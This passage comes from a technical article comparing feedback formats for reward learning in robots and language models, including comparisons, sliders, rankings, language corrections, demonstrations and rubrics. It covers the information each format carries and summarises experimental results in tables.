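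Christiano and colleagues came close to testing whether comparisons trap a learner in a local optimum when they tested comparisons against exact total rewards. The totals had no consistent advantage, which doesn't suggest that comparisons are especially prone to traps. But each learner collected clips with its own policy, so the two explored differently once their policies diverged. The results also measure reward, not how many learners got stuck.

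White and colleagues' simulated experiments have the same limits. They used the same networks and settings for ratings and comparisons, but each policy produced its own clips. A cleaner test would collect both ratings and comparisons of one fixed set of clips and train a policy on each type of feedback. Repeating the test with and without clips from the higher peak would show how much of the result depends on the feedback format and how much on the clips.

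### Language models

A language model can also get stuck in a local optimum because it rarely produces a better answer. Suppose a model answers a prompt adequately almost every time and brilliantly once in a million tries. If people compare 10,000 of its answers, the chance that they see a brilliant one is only about 1%.

The penalty for drift adds another obstacle. Even if a perfect reward model scores the brilliant answer 7 points above the adequate one, the best policy under the penalty with $\beta = 1$ multiplies the odds of the brilliant answer over the adequate one by only $e^7 \approx 1{,}100$. The model would still give the brilliant answer only about 0.1% of the time. Switching to ratings or exact scores wouldn't remove either obstacle.

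In offline training, nobody judges the answers the model learns to write later. Geng and colleagues trained a model to prefer three bold headings to two, and it ended up using 81 per answer. One comparison between an answer with 81 headings and one with three could have shown that the model had gone too far. Online training can catch such mistakes because people or a reward model compare the new answers.

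But online training doesn't guarantee better exploration. If all the new answers come from the model, the brilliant one will probably still be missing. An offline dataset might contain it if a stronger model or a person wrote some of the answers, just as the expert recordings showed the Atari learners behavior they would not have found themselves.

Some online algorithms for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) deliberately explore and come with proofs of how many comparisons they need. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) points out that in earlier proofs this number grows exponentially with $R_{\max}$, the scale of the reward. If it grows as $e^{R_{\max}}$, raising $R_{\max}$ from 5 to 10 multiplies it by about 148. Large values of $R_{\max}$ are common in practice, because one answer is often so much better than another that almost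 everyone prefers it.

As with the method of Wang, Liu and Jin, large gaps are hard to measure against a poor reference. If people compare eggs from settings 7 and 8 with eggs from setting 2, they choose the eggs from 7 in 98.2% of comparisons and the eggs from 8 in 99.9%. The robot would need a few hundred answers to tell from these rates that 8 is better than 7. If people compare 7 and 8 directly, they choose 8 in 95% of comparisons, so a few answers are enough.

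*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* introduces SE-POPO, an algorithm that still learns from comparisons but has a guarantee without the exponential term. This disproves earlier researchers' conjecture that the exponential growth might be unavoidable. The paper also argues that the growth was a limitation of the earlier algorithms themselves, not just a result of loose analysis.

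## How other kinds of feedback compare for the same human effort

Instead of choosing between two options, people can move a slider, put several clips in order, type an instruction, show the robot what to do or take over when it goes wrong. Most of these answers can carry more than one bit, but they may take longer and contain more mistakes. If people spend five seconds on a comparison and get 10% of them wrong, each answer gives the learner at most 0.53 bits. To make better use of the person's time, a format that takes ten seconds has to supply more than 1.06 bits, and the extra information has to be about something the learner needs.

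### A slider between two options

Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, proposes several kinds of comparative feedback for robots, including scaled comparisons. In a scaled comparison, a person watches two clips and moves a slider towards the better one, further for a stronger preference.

A developer can train the reward model to match the slider, much as Whitfill and Slocum train theirs to match the amounts people say they would pay. If the slider runs from −1 to 1 and someone sets it at 0.4 in favour of A, the target for $r(A) - r(B)$ is 0.4. Like a stated payment, the slider shows how strongly someone prefers one option, but not how good either option is. The strict judge of the robot cook's eggs would put it in the same position for plates marked 9 and 8 as for plates marked 2 and 1.

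A slider with 101 positions can carry up to $\log_2 101 \approx 6.7$ bits, but people can't place it that precisely. If the same preference could land anywhere within ten positions of the intended one, with equal probability, noise takes up about 4.4 bits and leaves about 2.3. People also use sliders differently. Someone who pushes the slider to the end whenever one plate is clearly better gives no more information than a plain comparison would.

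Bıyık also gives two rules for choosing which pair of clips to show with the slider next.

### Ranked lists built from ordinary comparisons

A learner can also get more from pairwise comparisons by reusing the same clips across them. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called LiRE. A person says only which of two clips is better, or that they are equal, and the program uses the answers to insert each new clip into a ranked list.

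Suppose the list contains seven plates of eggs, ranked from worst to best. The program has the person compare a new plate with the fourth. If the new plate is better, the person compares it with the sixth, and then with the fifth or seventh. Three answers are enough to find its place. If the person calls two plates equal, those plates share a place.

The program then fits the reward model to every pair in the list with an ordinary pairwise loss. In the experiments, 500 answers covered about 240 clips, whereas 500 separate pairs would cover 1,000, but the lists implied about 5,700 labelled pairs. A typical list sorted its clips into about nine groups, so the result resembles a nine-class rating scale, except that nobody had to define the classes.

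Choi and colleagues tested LiRE on robot-arm tasks with a simulated teacher and a fixed set of recordings. They also replaced the usual Bradley-Terry formula with the ratio formula that Zhao and colleagues considered, in which the chance of choosing an option is proportional to its reward. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 under the usual formula correspond to about 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1 under this one, which widens the reward gap between the best behaviour and the rest. The table gives average success rates over six runs with 500 answers.

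| Questions and formula | Box-close | Dial-turn | Lever-pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, usual formula | 10% | 50% | 51% |
| Ranked lists, usual formula | 23% | 66% | 58% |
| Separate pairs, ratio formula | 11% | 77% | 70% |
| Ranked lists, ratio formula | 52% | 79% | 96% |

Lists helped with both formulas on all three tasks. But on dial-turn, most of the improvement came from the formula, which a developer could adopt without changing the questions. On another task, sweep, LiRE succeeded 78% of the time, while a method that picks pairs on which several reward models disagree reached 94%.

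A reward model can pool separate pairs that resemble each other, so Choi and colleagues go too far in arguing that separate pairs can't show preference strength because no clip is compared with several others. Still, with 500 answers and the ratio formula, success on lever-pull rose from 70% with separate pairs to 99% with a single long list. On the same task, LiRE, the paper's list method, did better with 30% of its answers altered than separate pairs did with no errors. The advantage of lists shrank when the teacher called more pairs equal, because the lists then had fewer levels.

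One of the researchers gave 200 answers for each method on a button-pressing task. With the ratio formula, the success rate was 43% for separate pairs, 74% for SeqRank and 91% for LiRE. These results come from one person and one task, and the same number of answers may not take the same time with each method. Seeing the same clips again could speed people up, but the program has to wait for each answer before it can choose the next question, so several people can't easily work on one list at once.

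### Ranking several options in one query

A person can also rank a whole group at once. The usual way to learn from such a ranking is the Plackett-Luce model, which treats it as a series of choices: the person picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on. For options with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the correct order is

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49$$

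With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. A developer can instead split the ranking into all its pairs and use the pairwise loss. Choi and colleagues tried both on their lists, and the pairwise loss did better in most cases.

*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) directly compared rankings with pairs. The labeller was GPT-5.6 Luna, an AI model that processes images and text. It saw random still images of a simulated robot arm's attempts and either picked the better of two or ranked three, four or five. Every method asked about four groups of images in each of 182 rounds, or 728 groups in total. The table gives the final success rate in per cent, with the standard error over five runs.

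| Feedback | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 89 ± 5 | 39 ± 21 | 38 ± 16 |
| Pairs, with a written analysis first | 92 ± 5 | 39 ± 16 | 28 ± 12 |
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74 ± 11 | 40 ± 16 | 22 ± 6 |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86 ± 4 | 48 ± 19 | 41 ± 18 |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81 ± 10 | 54 ± 13 | 26 ± 6 |
| Rankings of 3, split into pairs | 83 ± 3 | 44 ± 19 | 36 ± 13 |
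| Rankings of 4, split into pairs | 84 ± 9 | 52 ± 16 | 45 ± 8 |
| Rankings of 5, split into pairs | 89 ± 7 | 47 ± 22 | 7 ± 4 |

A ranking of five can carry up to 6.9 bits, nearly seven times as much as a comparison, but rankings showed no advantage close to that size in the results. Pairs did best on Drawer Open and rankings had higher averages on the other two tasks, but most of the differences are small relative to the standard errors. Katkuri and colleagues note that on every task, at least one size of ranking was competitive, but picking the best of three sizes after seeing the results biases the comparison in favor of rankings.

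They also found no reliable difference between the two ways of fitting. The largest gap, 26% against 7% for rankings of five on Button Press, was no longer significant once they corrected for the number of tests.

Rankings didn't allow a large cut in the number of queries either. With one ranking of three per round instead of four, average success on Drawer Open was 49% with Plackett-Luce and 55% with the pairwise loss. Both methods failed completely in at least one run.

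A person would probably find a five-way ranking harder than the AI did. Sorting five options two at a time can take seven comparisons, so one ranking may require about as much judgement as seven ordinary questions. If the ranking improves the policy no more than a single comparison does, it is a poor use of human effort.

Rankings can suit long texts, where most of the effort goes into reading, even if they have little advantage for short clips. The InstructGPT labellers ranked up to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine carries at most 18.5 bits, or about 2.1 bits per answer read, while a separate comparison of two answers carries at most half a bit per answer read.

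### Telling the robot what to change

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) train a reward model on phrases such as "go slower" or "move farther from the stove". A person watches one clip of a robot at a time and types how the robot's behavior should change.

The program first has to learn what the phrases mean. It trains on pairs of clips, each labeled with a phrase that describes the difference, such as "move faster" if the robot is faster in the second clip. These training phrases don't indicate what anyone wants. Two networks learn to represent clips and phrases as points in the same space, so that adding the point for "move faster" to the point for a clip gives the point for a faster version of that clip.

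Learning what a particular person wants then works as follows:

1. The person watches a clip, which the program represents as $\phi$, and types a phrase, which it represents as $\psi$.
2. The program adds the two. The point $\phi + \psi$ stands for an imaginary clip with the requested change.
3. It trains the reward model to prefer the imaginary clip to the original, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
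4. It also samples phrases the person could have typed but didn't, and trains the reward model to prefer the requested change to those.

The last step uses information that a comparison doesn't contain. If someone asks for more distance from the stove when they could have asked for more speed, distance is probably the bigger problem. In simulation, training on both kinds of preference worked better than training on either alone.

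The main evidence is a study in which ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan. Each person answered 20 questions with each of the two methods, and half started with one method and half with the other. After every five questions, they rated the clip that scored highest under the reward learned so far.

Language took 11.3% less time per question than comparisons, even including the typing, and its average questionnaire score was 23.9% higher. Ratings of the robot's chosen clips were also significantly higher with language over the 20 questions as a whole. Nine of the ten people found language time-efficient, while one found comparisons time-efficient. More people were satisfied with the convenience of comparisons (eight) than with that of language (six).

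The gain in time makes sense because people watched one clip per question instead of two. The gain in information is probably smaller than one might expect from free text. The phrases in the training data concerned three features: the robot's speed, its distance from the pan and how well it picked up the spoon. If a phrase identifies one feature and one of two directions, there are six possible messages, so each phrase carries at most 2.6 bits. Per minute, that is still nearly three times the most a comparison can carry.

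Before anyone gave feedback, the researchers had to record 321 attempts and match them with phrases from a set of 496 sentences. Plain comparisons don't require this step. The robot also can't follow feedback about objects that were missing from the training data, whereas a person choosing between two clips can consider any visible object.

Yang and colleagues also tested a simpler version in which the robot learns no reward and moves to whichever recorded clip best fits the latest phrase. In simulation it improved quickly, but even with rich feedback it could get stuck alternating between good clips without reaching the best one, because it didn't retain earlier feedback.

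### Comparisons with written reasons

*Feedback Descent* adds a reason to each comparison. A language model proposes a new version of some text, and an evaluator compares it with the best version so far and explains the verdict. If the new version wins, it replaces the previous best. The model then uses all the explanations so far to write the next version.

The clearest test of the reasons was a search for drug-like molecules, which chemists can write as strings of text. The score combines how strongly a molecule is predicted to bind to a protein with how suitable it would be as a drug, and higher is better. The table gives the average best score across six proteins.

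| Feedback to the language model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Verdict and written feedback | 9.91 |
| Verdict only | 8.17 |
| None | 8.13 |
| Written feedback shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

Verdicts alone added almost nothing to independent attempts without feedback, while accurate explanations added a lot. Explanations improved on verdicts by 4.8 points for the protein ADRB1 but by 0.4 for CDK2, and ADRB1 accounts for nearly half of the average difference. The results may also vary considerably by chance, since on two of the three proteins where the researchers shuffled only part of the feedback, shuffling half gave better scores than shuffling a quarter.

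This experiment provides little evidence about human effort because software supplied the reasons, which included chemical measurements, docking results and searches for similar known compounds. Few people asked "which molecule is better?" could add all that in a sentence. The method also changes the text directly, without training a reward model or a policy. A verdict that is nearly useless to a language model writing its next attempt may still be useful to a reward model that pools it with hundreds of others.

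*Feedback Descent* explains the advantage by comparing reasons to gradients. Unlike "worse", a reason such as "make the horn more defined" indicates a direction for improvement. The paper argues that methods without such directions slow down exponentially as the number of dimensions grows, but Scheinberg and Xiong's result for error-free comparisons shows that this is too pessimistic for some problems.

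### Demonstrations and emergency stops

A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison because it implies a choice among many options. Suppose a robot can take five routes from the kitchen to a table, and an expert demonstrates the best one. This gives the robot the results of four comparisons, between the chosen route and each of the others. It doesn't show how the other four rank, which the robot will need if someone blocks the best route. Comparing all five routes in pairs would take ten questions and give the full order.

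Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version of this. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as distance travelled and contact with lava. Each piece of feedback then rules out some of the possible weights:

$$w^\top\big(\Phi(\text{preferred}) - \Phi(\text{rejected})\big) \ge 0$$

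where $w$ is the list of weights and $\Phi$ adds up the features of a behaviour. The smaller the remaining set of weights, the more the learner has found out.

The four types of feedback compared are demonstrations, pairwise comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A person gives a correction by improving on what the robot did, and an emergency stop by halting it. A stop implies that staying put is better than carrying on.

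With unlimited feedback, comparisons leave a smaller set of weights than any of the other three kinds of feedback. With only five pieces of feedback in a small grid world, demonstrations left the smallest set. This fits the routes example, where one demonstration is worth several comparisons but can't replace all of them.

The result for unlimited feedback depends on letting people compare any two behaviours, including ones that start in different places. Demonstrations and corrections only give information about behaviours that start in the same place. The proofs also assume that people never make mistakes. Larian and colleagues count each demonstration as one query, although steering a robot through a task might take a person much longer than choosing between two clips. Bıyık notes that human demonstrations are often flawed, partly because robots can be hard to operate remotely.

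In the simulations, the choice of questions mattered more than the feedback format. The simulations used 50 grid worlds with the same reward but different layouts, ten of which were kept for testing. When a teacher who knew the true reward picked informative layouts and feedback, the robot behaved perfectly in the test worlds with every format. With the same number of randomly chosen queries, it still made serious mistakes.

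In a second game, which had lava, random emergency stops taught the robot more than random comparisons. Two random clips rarely differed in whether the robot touched lava, while a stop usually came just before the robot touched it. A real learner doesn't know the reward yet, so it can't choose questions as well as this teacher, which already knows it.

### Turning corrections into comparisons

When a person takes over from a robot, the timing of the takeover and what they do next are informative. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang, 2026) uses both. Its data are 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects.

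The simplest approach gets one comparison from each correction by ranking the person's path above the path the robot had planned. A more detailed version compares the two paths at 30 matching points and assumes the person's path is better at each. A third approach draws comparisons from the period before the person stepped in. It assumes the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse, so it ranks each moment above the one after it.

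Wang tested the learned values in two ways. The first was to infer where the robot should have gone, scored by how far the inferred probabilities were from the right answer (zero is perfect). The 30-point version scored 0.07 and the single comparison scored 0.70. The second was to predict when the person would step in. Predictions using comparisons from before the correction were off by about 0.9 seconds on average, compared with 1.2 for the 30-point version. Results were similar for people whose corrections weren't in the training data.

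So a single correction can supply dozens of useful comparisons, but those comparisons aren't independent judgements. If the person stepped in late because they were distracted, all the comparisons from before that moment are unreliable. The goal test is also easier than it sounds, since the program had the true goals during training. Wang neither used the learned values to control a robot nor compared corrections with ordinary pairwise questions, so it is unclear whether corrections or questions would produce better behaviour for the same amount of a person's time.

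### Rubrics and automatic checks

A rubric is a checklist for judging one answer. A rubric for medical advice might cover whether the dose is right, whether the answer mentions side effects and whether it is polite. Ten yes-or-no items carry up to ten bits, and they measure absolute quality, because an answer can fail all of them regardless of how it compares with other answers.

Someone still has to decide how much each item on the list matters, and comparisons can help. Suppose people prefer the answer with the right dose 95% of the time when two answers differ only in that, and the polite answer 60% of the time when they differ only in politeness. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the right dose is worth $\ln(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$ and politeness $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. A weight can still be high because the difference is obvious rather than important. Comparisons can also reflect qualities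 that nobody put on the list, which is a reason to combine them with the list, much as *HelpSteer2-Preference* combined comparisons with ratings.

For some tasks, a program can check answers, for instance by testing whether they follow a formatting instruction. This takes no human time per answer. *Feedback Descent* uses such checks to improve the instructions given to a language model. It sorts examples by whether the old instructions, the new ones, both or neither led to a correct response. A language model then suggests what distinguishes the cases where the results differ, and the method discards suggestions that fail a statistical test.

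With the small model Qwen3-8B, *Feedback Descent* scored higher on four tests than GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains the model itself on numerical rewards. The gap was wide on a fact-checking test (60.0 against 38.7) and narrow on following instructions (38.8 against 35.9). GEPA, which also learns from written feedback but was designed specifically to improve instructions, did better than *Feedback Descent* on two of the four tests. Explanations of what went wrong can therefore be useful even when an exact score is available, at least for rewriting instructions.

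A model can know the rubric without knowing where its answer falls short of it. In another experiment, language models wrote code to draw pictures, and an AI judged the pictures against a description of a style such as stained glass. Even when the models had the judge's full description from the start, five rounds of comparisons with comments produced drawings that beat the originals in nearly all the settings, though the extra attempts may account for part of the improvement.

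### The formats side by side

The ceilings below are for a single answer with no mistakes. A dash in the last column means the experiments described here used automatic or simulated feedback, or did not time people.

| Format | Ceiling in bits | Preference strength | Absolute quality | Measured human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 1, or 1.58 with "equal" | Only from how consistently people choose | No | 3–5 seconds for short clips (Christiano and colleagues) |
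| Rating or good-or-bad label | 1 with two classes, 2.6 with six | Roughly, from the distance between classes | Yes, roughly | 14.0 a minute, against 8.7 comparisons (White and colleagues) |
| Slider or stated payment | 6.7 with 101 positions | Yes | No | 6–10% longer than choosing, for payments (Whitfill and Slocum) |
| List built from comparisons | 1.58 per answer | Partly, from places in the list | No | About two answers per clip (Choi and colleagues) |
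| Ranking of five at once | 6.9 | Partly, from places in the ranking | No | – |
| Phrase such as "go slower" | 2.6 with six possible messages | Shows which change matters most | No | 11.3% less time than a comparison (Yang and colleagues) |
| Comparison with a written reason | Depends on the length | If the reason includes it | If the reason includes it | – |
| Demonstration | 2.3 for the best of five routes | No | No | – |
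| Correction | Depends on the possible changes | No | Partly, since people step in when behaviour is unacceptable | – |
| Rubric with ten yes-or-no items | 10 | Only once the items have weights | Yes | – |
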